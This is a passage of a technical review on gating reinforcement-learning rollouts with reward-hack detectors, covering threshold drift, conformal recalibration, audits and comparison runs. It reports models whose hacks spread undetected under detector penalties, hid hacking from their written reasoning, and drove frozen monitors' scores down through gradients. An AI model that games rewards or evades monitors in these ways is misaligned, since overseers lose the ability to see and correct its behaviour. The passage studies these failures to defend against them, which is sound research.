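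Both methods assume label shift, which *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes as a change in how common each class is while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If that assumption fails, the correction can make things worse. Suppose 40% of rollouts are hacks, but a new style of hack has cut recall from 0.9 to 0.5. The detector now flags 23% of rollouts, and the formula gives a base rate of 21%. The corrected probability that an unflagged rollout is a hack is about 3%, but the true figure is 26%. An increase in false flags makes the estimated base rate too high instead. If the false positive rate rises to 0.15 while hacks are still at 0.09%, the estimate is 12%, and the gate starts intervening on flagged rollouts, nearly all of which are honest.

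Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether a monitor can detect such changes in decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort customer requests. Their work doesn't involve training gates, but the monitoring problem is similar. When only the frequencies of the correct answers changed, monitors based on the model's confidence or its internal representations detected the change in at most 1% of trials. A test that compared the last 50 predicted labels with their usual frequencies detected 95% of these changes with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 99% with a 4-billion-parameter one, typically after about 36 items. In trials with no change, it raised false alarms 6% and 10% of the time, respectively.

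The same test also reacted to 97% and 94% of changes in subject matter, so developers can't conclude from an alarm alone that the base rate is the cause. They need to label some current rollouts before they apply the correction.

### Moving thresholds in semi-supervised learning

Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns partly from its own predictions on unlabelled data, have for years adjusted their thresholds without labels. *FixMatch* (2020) accepts a prediction as a training label only if the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold of 0.95. Zhang's *FlexMatch* (2021) lowers that threshold for difficult classes.

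Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, replaced the preset value with a running average of the model's own confidence:

τₜ = λτₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × (average confidence in the current batch)

The threshold starts at one divided by the number of classes, and λ controls how slowly it changes. For each class, the method then multiplies the threshold by how strongly the model has recently predicted that class relative to the most strongly predicted class. With two classes, a symmetric threshold such as 0.95 excludes every score between 0.05 and 0.95, a wide abstention band. Fewer examples fall in that band as the model becomes more confident, so Wang and colleagues argue for a low threshold early and a higher one later.

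| Error rate on test images | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 24.8% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 labels | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 46.4% | 39.9% | 38.0% |
| STL-10, 40 labels | 36.0% | 29.2% | 15.6% |
| SVHN, 40 labels | 3.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 labels per class | 43.7% | 41.9% | 40.6% |

Moving thresholds helped most when labels were scarce, as with 40 labels on STL-10, a set of photographs. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, FlexMatch did worse than the fixed threshold. FreeMatch did best there, but only after its developers restricted the threshold to between 0.90 and 0.95 because lower values had hurt early training. They also tested a scheme that accepts a preset share of predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, its error rate was 16.7%, compared with 7.5% for the fixed threshold and 4.9% for FreeMatch.

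Later gains have been smaller. *MTSSL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made the threshold a learned parameter, which raised FreeMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 62.0% to 63.1% but made no difference on SVHN with 40 labels. In several of its experiments, runs with very different thresholds had almost identical accuracy curves. *μMatch* (2026) compared six threshold settings for finding structures in electron-microscope images. On one dataset, the settings did not differ significantly, and a constant 0.9 did best.

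When Liu and colleagues' method learned its threshold without an extra penalty term, the threshold rose above 1 and the method rejected every example, because rejected examples add nothing to the loss. A gate's edges would move apart in the same way if developers tuned them to minimise errors among the rollouts the gate judges, with no penalty for rollouts that fall in the band.

FreeMatch's rule for individual classes would be a poor choice for a gate. It lowers the threshold for classes that the model seldom predicts, on the assumption that the model hasn't learned them yet. But early in a run, hacks are seldom predicted because they are rare. If the average predicted probability of a hack were 5%, the rule would set the hack threshold at about a twentieth of the threshold for clean rollouts, then raise it as hacks spread. Given the base rates, the threshold should instead start high and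 fall as hacks spread. The classifier in semi-supervised learning also improves as it trains, whereas a frozen detector does not. Another weakness is that FreeMatch and SoftMatch rely mainly on statistics from predictions on unlabelled data. *ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for outlining organs in medical scans, partly addresses this by using labelled scans to guide the thresholds.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

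Periodic recalibration handles all three kinds of change, as long as the detector can still separate the classes. The developers label a random sample of current rollouts, recalibrate the scores and recalculate the two edges of the abstention band. The difficulty is deciding when to do this. In the 2025 penalty run where hacking broke out, hacks went from a handful to about 20% of rollouts in about 50 steps, so sampling every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

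Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use the errors to detect a change in the data, and then recalibrate. For each possible starting point in the current window, they take the size of the difference between the number of errors since that point and the target number, and divide it by the square root of the number of examples since that point. If any result is too large, they start a new stage and recalibrate on data from that stage. Within a stage, each calibration period is three times as long as the last, so the threshold changes less often while the data stay stable.

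Suppose the target false positive rate is 5%, and the gate has wrongly flagged 7 of the last 100 audited clean rollouts. That is 2 more than expected, and dividing this excess by the square root of the number of rollouts gives 2/√100 = 0.2. If 5 of the 7 were among the latest 20 rollouts, where only 1 was expected, the same calculation gives 4/√20 = 0.89. Repeating it from many starting points reveals a recent change that is harder to see in the longer average.

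The alarm level in Liang and colleagues' proof is far too high for a gate. Even if every audited example were an error, triggering the alarm would take at least 885 labels. Developers would have to use simulation to set a lower level and accept some false alarms. The proof also assumes that the detector was trained on separate data and that the examples are independent, but rollouts from a model in training are not independent.

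### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every labelled example instead of waiting for an alarm. Their update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the working rate, errₜ is 1 if the latest example was an error and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. To control false routing, a gate could apply the rule to the clean rollouts in an audit, with the act threshold set so that a share αₜ of earlier clean scores lie above it. With α = 0.05 and the step size of 0.005 that they used, one false flag lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.525%, which raises the threshold. Each clean rollout that the gate leaves alone adds 0.025 points, so 19 of them cancel one false flag.

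Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on forecasts of how much share prices would vary, with a target of 90% of outcomes inside the predicted range. A fixed rule fell well short of that target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule stayed close to the target over windows of 500 trading days for all 12 stocks they examined.

The rule also has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. After T labelled examples, the average error rate differs from α by at most

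(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

With the numbers above, the bound is 191/T, which is 19 percentage points after 1,000 labels and one point after 19,100. A step size of 0.05 would bring it down to one point after only 2,000 labels, but a single false flag would then cut the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, and the gate would hardly intervene.

### Why a good long-run average is not enough

A missed hack changes the weights of the model that writes the next batch, whereas a missed outcome in a share-price forecast doesn't change the next day's prices. Suppose a gate's target is to miss 10% of hacks. Over 400 steps, it catches every hack for 360 steps and misses every hack for 40 steps in a row. If hacks are equally common throughout, it meets its target exactly. But in the 2025 run, hacking took off in about 50 steps even though the detector was catching nine in ten hacks, so 40 steps with no detection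 could well be enough for hacking to take off. Making the gate more cautious afterwards brings the average miss rate back to the target but doesn't restore the old weights.

Liang and colleagues prove that predictions can have perfect average coverage while carrying no information at any step. A gate would do the equivalent if it flagged no clean rollouts on 95 of every 100 steps and all of them on the other five, for an average false positive rate of 5%. Liang and colleagues therefore add up the size of the gap between the actual and target rates at each step, so that opposite errors can't cancel.

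The update rule also pushes the error rate up when it is below target. If a detector catches every hack, the rule keeps loosening the threshold until the gate misses 10% of them. Developers can prevent this by limiting how far the threshold may loosen, but this gives up the part of the guarantee that keeps the error rate from staying below target.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show that controlling the average error tightly can make a method perform worse at individual steps, even when the data don't change. They require the average error to stay within κT^(−β) of the target after every T examples, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. Up to β = ½, a method can meet this requirement on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction at each step on unchanging data, apart from constant factors. Above ½, it has to keep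 departing from the best threshold to meet the requirement. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size satisfies it with β = 1.

Shrinking the steps over time makes the threshold more stable but slower to respond to a hack that first appears late in a run. Gui and colleagues instead use the ordinary conformal threshold and override it only when the average is about to leave its permitted range. A gate could combine this method with the drift alarm, which checks for bursts too short to show up in an average.

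### How well the methods hold up under real shifts

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how quickly uncertainty estimates fail as new data move away from the original data. The study compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, such as one on the strength of concrete at different ages. Each method had to give a range that contained the true value 95% of the time, and the researchers tuned it only on the original data.

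On new data of the same kind, the conformal methods' prediction sets contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, which included concrete older than any in the training data, the average fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an answer. The other method reweighted its old labelled examples to resemble the new data and abstained when too few of them were relevant. It abstained on 85% of cases under this shift, and its prediction sets contained the true value in about 95% of the cases it answered. On the concrete data, that figure was only 67%, based on few answered cases.

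These are numerical predictions, so the percentages don't apply to a gate, but the reason for the failure does. Reweighting old hacks can't supply information about a kind of hack that resembles none of them. Tuning didn't help either. Improvements on the original data predicted improvements under mild shift but barely correlated with those under the hardest shift (0.04), so developers can't choose the best gate for unfamiliar hacks by comparing candidates on familiar ones.

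Saeed and colleagues tested the effect of fresh labels by retraining their decision models on a series of new tasks. After each batch of labelled data, they used 160 held-out items to certify a new abstention threshold for that task. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered items, with 90% confidence.

| Task, after the last retraining | Small model: answered / errors among answers | Larger model: answered / errors among answers |
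|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% / 11.6% | 85.7% / 4.7% |
| Customer requests, some outside the listed options | 44.5% / 4.5% | 67.0% / 3.5% |
| Financial news topics | 1.2% / 40% | 7.3% / 27% |
| Banking questions, 77 categories | 0% | 0% |

Recertification was clearly useful for the customer requests, where the old thresholds had made both models abstain on everything. Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 items fragile, citing the small model's 11.6% error rate on its original tasks. However, the amount by which that rate is above the limit is within sampling error, and the table covers only one training run per model.

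The errors on financial news have a different explanation. The small model got 2 of its 5 answers wrong, and the larger one got 6 of 22 wrong. At this target, a threshold must accept at least 22 of the 160 certification items (14%) to pass, so a threshold certified on financial news should have answered far more than 1.2% of new items. The system assigns each item to the task it most resembles and applies that task's threshold, so the few answers probably came from items assigned to the wrong task. A gate with separate thresholds for different kinds of rollout would have the same weakness.

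Tightening the threshold after an alarm, until new labels arrive, had mixed results. On a test of general knowledge, it cut the share of trials with too many errors from 98% to 44% for the small model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the customer requests, it raised the share from 20% to 38% for the small model, because the model gave fewer answers and those it still gave were no more accurate. Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds to every item, with no alarm, produced the fewest violations overall, but Saeed and colleagues found this after the fact and say it needs confirmation.

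### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Some decisions apply to the whole run instead of one rollout, such as changing from screening to a penalty once hacks become common. If one threshold controls that decision, small fluctuations in the hack rate can switch the penalty on and off repeatedly. Hysteresis avoids this by using a higher threshold for starting the penalty than for stopping it. Between the two thresholds, the current setting stays in place.

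In this invented example, developers estimate the share of hacks at regular checks. One rule applies a penalty whenever the estimate is above 8%. The other starts the penalty when the estimate rises above 8% and stops it when the estimate falls below 4%.

| Check | Estimated share of hacks | Penalty with one threshold | Penalty with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Off | Off |
| 2 | 7% | Off | Off |
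| 3 | 9% | On | On |
| 4 | 7% | Off | On |
| 5 | 9% | On | On |
| 6 | 6% | Off | On |
| 7 | 7% | Off | On |
| 8 | 3% | Off | Off |
| 9 | 5% | Off | Off |

The single threshold switches the penalty on or off four times, and hysteresis does so twice. Hysteresis keeps the penalty on at checks 4, 6 and 7, while hacks are still fairly common, but this adds three periods in which honest rollouts can receive a false penalty.

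The gap should be wider than the noise in the estimate. With the detector used above and a base rate of 6%, an estimate from one batch typically varies by 2.2 points. An average over ten batches varies by 0.7 points, so a gap of 4 points is ample unless attempts at the same problem are strongly correlated.

The flagged share, and the estimate with it, can fall because the penalty has made hacks rarer, in which case stopping it could let them return, or because the model has moved to hacks that the detector misses. Hysteresis doesn't distinguish these cases, so developers should label a sample of unflagged rollouts before they switch the penalty off.

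## When training pressure changes what the detector sees

A gate that lowers the reward of flagged rollouts also affects which hacks survive training. Hacks that the detector scores high lose their reward and become rare, while hacks it scores low keep their reward and spread. The gate therefore changes how the remaining hacks score, unlike ordinary base-rate drift, which changes how many hacks there are.

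### Selection without intent

Suppose 200 of every 10,000 rollouts are hacks, in a mix of styles. The detector puts 150 of them in the act zone, 40 in the abstention band and 10 in the clean zone. The gate penalises the act zone and trains on everything else as usual. If each step makes the penalised hacks 10% rarer and the others 3% more common, the counts change as follows:

| Step | Hacks in act zone | Hacks in band | Hacks in clean zone | All hacks | Recall at act threshold |
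|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 | 75% |
| 25 | 11 | 84 | 21 | 116 | 9% |
| 50 | 1 | 175 | 44 | 220 | Under 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 769 | 192 | 961 | 0% |

The detector scores each style of hack the same way at every step, yet its recall falls from 75% to zero by step 100. Training seems to be going well at step 25, when flagged hacks have fallen by 93% and total hacks by 42%, but by step 100 there are nearly five times as many hacks as at the start. Growth rates would not stay constant in a real run, but unflagged hacks would keep spreading as long as they earned more reward than the average rollout.

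The fallback rule affects where hacks accumulate. If the gate drops rollouts in the band, the 40 hacks there get no direct reinforcement, and their number stays roughly constant in this example. Only the number in the clean zone grows, to 192.

All of this can happen without the model knowing that a detector exists, because its rollouts vary and training reinforces the ones that pass the detector with their reward intact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help developers measure the effect in a real run.

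### A penalty that replaced one hack with another

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT, their routing method, with an ordinary reward penalty on the arithmetic task, where the detector caught only one kind of hack. Before reinforcement learning, 4.7% of rollouts were hacks and 2.0% were detectable hacks, so recall was about 43%. With no intervention, the detectable hack spread to most rollouts. With the penalty, it disappeared, but a hack that the detector never flags rose from 1.6% to about 26% of rollouts, so recall fell to zero. The pattern was similar at every penalty size they tried.

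The penalty reduced hacking overall, from most rollouts to about a quarter. But developers who relied on this detector would see no hacks at all and, Ward and colleagues warn, might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't hacking.

Ward and colleagues deliberately studied environments where penalties fail in this way, so their result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens elsewhere.

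### Falling accuracy during a run

In their 2025 round, Wong and colleagues compared their detectors' accuracy over the first ten and last ten training steps. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in runs that ended in hacking. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose modestly. They caution that they had too few runs to tie the drop to hacking or to establish that the model was evading the detectors.

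A change in the base rate could produce a similar drop in accuracy, even if the detector treats each class the same way as before. For a detector with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate, accuracy falls 15 points, from 95% when hacks are almost absent to 80% when they make up 60% of rollouts.

This explanation could apply to the probe but fits the judge poorly. The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but was right only about half the time, so most of its errors were false positives. More hacks should therefore have raised its accuracy. Tracking recall and the false positive rate separately would show which explanation was right.

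### When the ranking reverses

Jiang and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their detectors still ranked rollouts from the model in training. AUC is the chance that a random shortcut scores above a random honest rollout. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because shortcuts then usually score lower than honest rollouts.

One detector was a text classifier based on word frequencies. When the researchers used its score as a penalty, its AUC on passing rollouts fell from 0.96 to between 0.13 and 0.18 over steps 121 to 240. In that period, 46% of passing training rollouts were shortcuts, and 339 of the 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. Most of these shortcuts came from a few runs, so the interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.08 to 0.78.

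Selection can push the detector's AUC below 0.5 because shortcuts that the detector scores higher than honest rollouts lose their reward. The remaining shortcuts may then score lower than most honest rollouts.

No threshold can repair such a ranking. Suppose a threshold has recall r and false positive rate f. The share r of shortcuts above it all outrank the share 1 − f of honest rollouts below it, so

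AUC ≥ r(1 − f) ≥ r − f

Youden's index, the fraction of shortcuts caught minus the fraction of honest rollouts flagged, can't exceed the AUC at any threshold. With an AUC of 0.14, the index is at most 0.14 and may be negative at every threshold. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, catching half of the shortcuts would mean flagging 94% of honest rollouts.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve this either. With the LeetCode rewards used earlier and a 35% solve rate, an index of 0.14 would require a penalty of almost 14 to make hacking earn less on average than honest effort. If the index is negative, no penalty can do this.

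Developers could turn an AUC of 0.14 into 0.86 by reversing the scores, but they would need fresh labels to know that the detector's ranking had flipped. A penalty on low scores would then favour the original shortcuts, which score high.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their main detector on the same rollouts without using it in the reward. This detector reads the model's activations and learns from labels for attempted shortcuts, whether or not they succeed. It flagged 96% of the shortcuts. The difference can't come from the labels, because the text detector was trained on the same labelled data. Nor did the activation detector depend on being kept out of the reward, as the results for different penalties show:

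| Detector used as the penalty | AUC, steps 61–120 | AUC, steps 121–240 | Shortcuts among passing solutions to new problems, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.68 | 0.14 | 19.8% |
| Activations during code generation | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.5% |
| Self-report probe, refitted labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| 22 features of the finished files | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.2% |
| 7 of those features | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.7% |

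A simple detector using 22 features of the code and tests held up just as well as one that read activations. A likely explanation is that some features are part of what makes a shortcut work, while others only tend to accompany it. Training can remove the second kind without reducing the reward from the shortcut.

A detector's accuracy on shortcuts that survive another detector's penalty is also a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty itself. The seven-feature detector had an AUC of 0.96 on the shortcuts that survived the text penalty. But when Jiang and colleagues used it as the penalty in separate runs, 10.5% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps were shortcuts.

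### Penalising written reasoning

The same pressure can affect the evidence a detector uses. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by a relative 61%, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

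If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison covers only one run of each kind. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

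### How recall affects honesty

A penalty based on a detector can also produce honest behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines when it does. Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training responses, with a dataset of 65,000 examples that pair truthful and deceptive responses.

Under GRPO, some of the resulting models evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. But it produced honest models when the detector's recall was high enough, or when the KL term held the model close enough to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

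These results fit the selection effect. Higher recall leaves fewer undetected lies for training to reward, and a stronger KL term limits how far the model can move towards them. Training on a fixed dataset can't reinforce new lies that the model discovers during training. But high recall before training is reassuring only if the detector would also catch the lies that the model could learn to produce later.

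### Monitors that kept working

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026). They trained a monitor on the activations of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B before reinforcement learning had taught it to hack. The training text came from a different model and included both hacks and honest solutions. They then froze the monitor and used its scores to adjust the reward. Tokens that scored above 0.5 received a penalty, and a response with at least 20 tokens above 0.7 lost its reward for passing the tests.

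Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the model solved more new problems honestly than without the monitor. A linear probe used the same way had similar results. After training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 553 labelled responses from an earlier model through the newly trained models. The frozen monitors still flagged nearly all of the 278 hacks, with few false alarms.

This is good evidence that the monitors' inputs had not changed enough to hide familiar hacks. It is weaker evidence against selection, because all the supplied hacks came from an earlier model, and a hack that survives training may look different. The hacking rate came from rules that check final answers for known exploit patterns, so those rules could also miss a new kind of hack. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also looked at outputs from the earlier hacking model before choosing the response threshold, so the monitor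 was not developed entirely in advance.

Putting the monitor's score directly into the training loss had a very different outcome. Gradients then passed through the frozen monitor, so training could lower the score by changing the model's activations. By step 720, none of the four monitors tested this way flagged any of the supplied hacks in any run, even in runs where hacking had stayed low. One of them still ranked hacking tokens above honest ones, with an AUC of 0.992 to 0.993.

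That monitor's scores had shifted, but their order stayed almost intact, whereas the ranking of Jiang and colleagues' text detector had reversed. A lower threshold might therefore have restored the monitor's alarms, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this.

### What developers can do

The best-tested option is to keep the detector out of the reward. On the arithmetic task, hacks the detector missed stayed at about their starting rates under GRAFT, compared with 26% under a penalty. Screening is only a partial fix because it still reinforces missed hacks. GRAFT could also fail if missed hacks became common for some other reason, since the deployed model could then learn from them.

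Refreshing the detector might help, but none of these experiments tested it during a run. Jiang and colleagues improved their self-report probe by refitting it on more complete labels, but the data was collected before training. For a refresh to counter selection, the new labels must include current rollouts from the band and the clean zone, because labels from the act zone alone would leave out the surviving hacks. If the AUC on these labels is still high, new thresholds may be enough. If the detector no longer ranks hacks above clean rollouts, it needs retraining. Training then starts selecting for hacks that the updated detector misses.

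Nobody has tested widening the band in response to this pressure. A wider band should help when surviving hacks score just below the act threshold and the fallback rule stops reinforcing them. It can't catch the hacks that Ward and colleagues' detector labels as clean, and if the ranking is reversed, so that honest work scores higher than hacks, it would include far more honest work than hacks. Hacks that score below the clean edge also keep their full reward, so lowering that edge makes selection favour hacks with even lower scores.

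A second detector can act as an alarm if developers keep it out of the reward. In a partial test of this, Jiang and colleagues' unused detector flagged 96% of the shortcuts that survived the text penalty. They did not test whether pausing or correcting a run in response would have prevented the hacking. The second detector should use different evidence from the first so that it doesn't miss the same shortcuts. If developers added it to the penalty after an alarm, it would come under the same selection pressure, and they would need another detector to check it.

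## Auditing the gate and judging whether it works

Developers can't keep adding detectors to check other detectors, so at some point they need an audit to measure how often the gate is wrong. They also need comparison runs to find out whether the gate improved the trained model.

### Why flagged examples are not enough

The audit that takes the least work labels only the rollouts in the act zone. This measures precision but doesn't measure how many hacks the gate missed, because those are all outside the zone. For example, a gate that flags ten rollouts, all of them hacks, has perfect precision even if it missed a thousand others.

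Social media platforms face the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and it left nearly all of those up. But it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and an audit of only the removed comments would not have revealed the roughly 67,000 it missed.

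### The stratified audit

A stratified audit samples each zone separately:

1. Save a set of recent rollouts with their scores, and count the rollouts in each zone.
2. Draw a random sample from each zone.
3. Label the samples without showing the auditor their scores or zones.
4. Multiply the share of unwanted rollouts in each sample by the size of its zone.
5. Add up the results. Recall is the act zone's estimate divided by the total.

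Suppose developers save 10,000 rollouts and audit 100 from each zone.

| Zone | Rollouts | Unwanted, of 100 audited | Estimated unwanted | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 300 | 90 | 270 | 247 to 285 |
| Band | 700 | 30 | 210 | 149 to 280 |
| Clean | 9,000 | 1 | 90 | 2 to 490 |
| All | 10,000 | 121 of 300 | 570 | |

The act zone catches 270 of an estimated 570 unwanted rollouts, or 47%. Another 37% are in the band and 16% are in the clean zone. Without the weighting in step 4, the raw counts would give a base rate of 40% instead of 5.7%, and a recall of 74% instead of 47%.

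The least certain figure is the 90 in the clean zone, which comes from one hit in 100. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the other two estimates are right, recall could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

The audit could easily have found no unwanted rollouts in the clean zone. Even if they make up 1% of the zone, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. With a yes-or-no gate, finding none in a sample of the unflagged rollouts would make the estimated recall exactly 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) shows an example in which such samples bias the estimate strongly upward.

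### Where to spend the next labels

More labels help most in zones that are large and contain a mixture of wanted and unwanted rollouts. If a zone has N rollouts and a share p of them are unwanted, its best share of the labels is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

This gives 90 for the act zone, 321 for the band and 896 for the clean zone. With 600 more labels, the developers should put about 490 in the clean zone, 110 in the band and none in the act zone, which already has more than its share. If the rates stay the same, this reduces the typical error in the total from 96 rollouts to 44. Splitting the labels equally would reduce it to 55. The range for the clean zone narrows to roughly 34 to 200.

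*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, follows the same principle. It also requires auditors to use pilot data to fix the allocation before they see the final results. But its general error bound is too loose for rare hacks. Adapted to yes-or-no labels, the bound would put the total in the first audit at 570, plus or minus about 1,230.

The allocation formula fails if the pilot sample contains no positives from the clean zone, because p is then zero and the zone gets no more labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot sample.

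They also reduced the number of labels they needed by dividing the unflagged comments further. They trained a second classifier, sorted the comments by its score and sampled from each part of the ranking. With the best settings, this took about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still supply the labels. When auditing a gate, the second classifier should use different evidence from the detector, because the detector's own score may not separate the hacks it misses from honest work.

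### When the auditor is wrong

In the clean zone, the auditor's false positives can outnumber the real hacks. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand involves a pregnancy, even a small false positive rate produces more false cases than true ones. It therefore corrects for errors only within a group of reports where 78% involve a pregnancy.

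Wong and colleagues checked the model that grades their medical answers against blinded human judgments, and the two agreed on 48 of 50. Agreement of 96% is good enough for many purposes, but an auditor who wrongly labelled 4% of clean rollouts as hacks would report about four false hits and perhaps one real one in a clean-zone sample of 100. A second person should check every hit from the clean zone.

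A different language model may not be an independent auditor. Wong and colleagues examined three runs trained against Qwen3 235B as the judge. Qwen's accuracy fell by 43% on these runs, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. For code, it is safer to run the real tests and check whether the response overrides them.

The labels should also record more than "hack" or "clean". Wong and colleagues use five categories: correct, incorrect, successful hack, failed hack, and correct solution that also overrides the tests. With these labels, developers can recalculate the gate's error rates under a broader definition of hacking without repeating the audit.

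### Comparison runs

A gate can have low error rates in an audit and still make no difference to the finished model. The following runs separate the gate's effect from the effects of other factors.

| Comparison run | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No intervention | The model would not have learned the behaviour anyway |
| Random gate with the same flag rate | Any gate that disrupted training as much would have worked |
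| Perfect detector, where one exists | A failure comes from the detector, when the intervention itself is at fault |
| Same gate without its band | The band helped, when one threshold would have done as well |

Hacking doesn't always appear, even with no intervention. On Wong and colleagues' easiest problem set, 40% of unmonitored runs never became hacking runs, so a useless gate would have a 16% chance of producing two clean runs in a row. That chance falls below 5% only with four in a row. Runs must also be long enough for hacking to appear, since it started about 70 steps later on the easiest problems than on the hardest. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and found only minor differences.

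Comparing a gated model only with a run that had no intervention can also make the gate look too good. When Ward and colleagues trained on the arithmetic task without a gate, two of three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate ended far below the untrained model's. A gated model could beat that average without having learned anything, so developers should compare it with the untrained model too. Another run in an environment without the loophole shows how much the model could have learned.

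The random gate is needed because flagging has side effects no matter which rollouts are flagged. For example, screening out random rollouts shrinks the batch, which can delay hacking by slowing all learning. To match the flag rate, developers can record how many rollouts the real gate flags at each step and flag the same number at random in the comparison run. Wong and colleagues included a close equivalent, a detector with 50% accuracy, but it flags about half of all rollouts, so its flag rate doesn't match a typical detector's.

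If hacking continues even when screening uses true labels, a better detector won't fix it. This happened in four of Wong and colleagues' ten runs because their definition of a hack was too narrow.

To test the band, developers need to compare it with two single-threshold runs, one with the threshold at the band's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. The band is worth keeping if it beats both. If the fallback is a better judge, a third run should send that judge the same number of rollouts as the band does, but chosen at random. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filters and other masking methods, but not with a version of SGTM that had no unlabelled group. Comparing it with that version would test whether the band lets the removable weights absorb unwanted knowledge, as the theory predicts.

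The extra components in routing need their own controls. Ward and colleagues trained one model on only the trusted anchor problems. It improved only slightly at arithmetic, so the anchors alone don't explain GRAFT's gain there. They also tuned the learning rate separately for several methods, which makes the comparison fairer than using the rate that suits the new method for all of them.

### A control that exposed a false success

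A 2026 blog post that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work shows how a gate can seem to work for the wrong reason. Its author wanted to route hacks in the LeetCode environment without labelling any rollouts. The post used a steering vector as the detector. This vector is a direction in the model's activations, given by the average difference between pairs of cheating and honest solutions.

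To save time, the author added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of roughly 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps. After the author deleted the removable weights, the model hacked in none of the test attempts, compared with 32% without routing. But a direction calculated from the difference between vampires and werewolves also reduced hacking to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9%.

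The added examples were all hacks, with no honest solutions from the same source, so the detector only had to distinguish the added text from the model's own writing, not recognise hacking. An unrelated direction could also separate the two kinds of text.

The author then collected rollouts from a run with no added examples and tested the vectors on them as classifiers, using an F-score (from 0 to 1) that weighted precision more than recall. No vector made without true labels scored above 0.5, while one fitted to the true labels reached 0.69.

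A random gate would not have exposed this problem, because the intended direction did better than the random one. Developers should therefore also test a placebo detector, built the same way as the real one but for an irrelevant distinction. If they need to add hacks to a batch, they should also add honest solutions from the same source.

The author also used the vectors to set the starting weights of the removable part, with no gate. Deleting that part reduced hacking from 53% to 19.5%. However, a control with the direction reversed ended at 22%, so there is little evidence that the direction mattered.

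Shilov and colleagues varied both the share of missing labels and the false positive rate in Appendix D of their SGTM paper, so the post is wrong to say that earlier gradient-routing papers varied only the share of missing labels. Developers can plot their own detector's recall and false positive rate on those results to see which thresholds favour routing over filtering. The false flags in that experiment were random, so the results don't show what happens when false flags follow a pattern.

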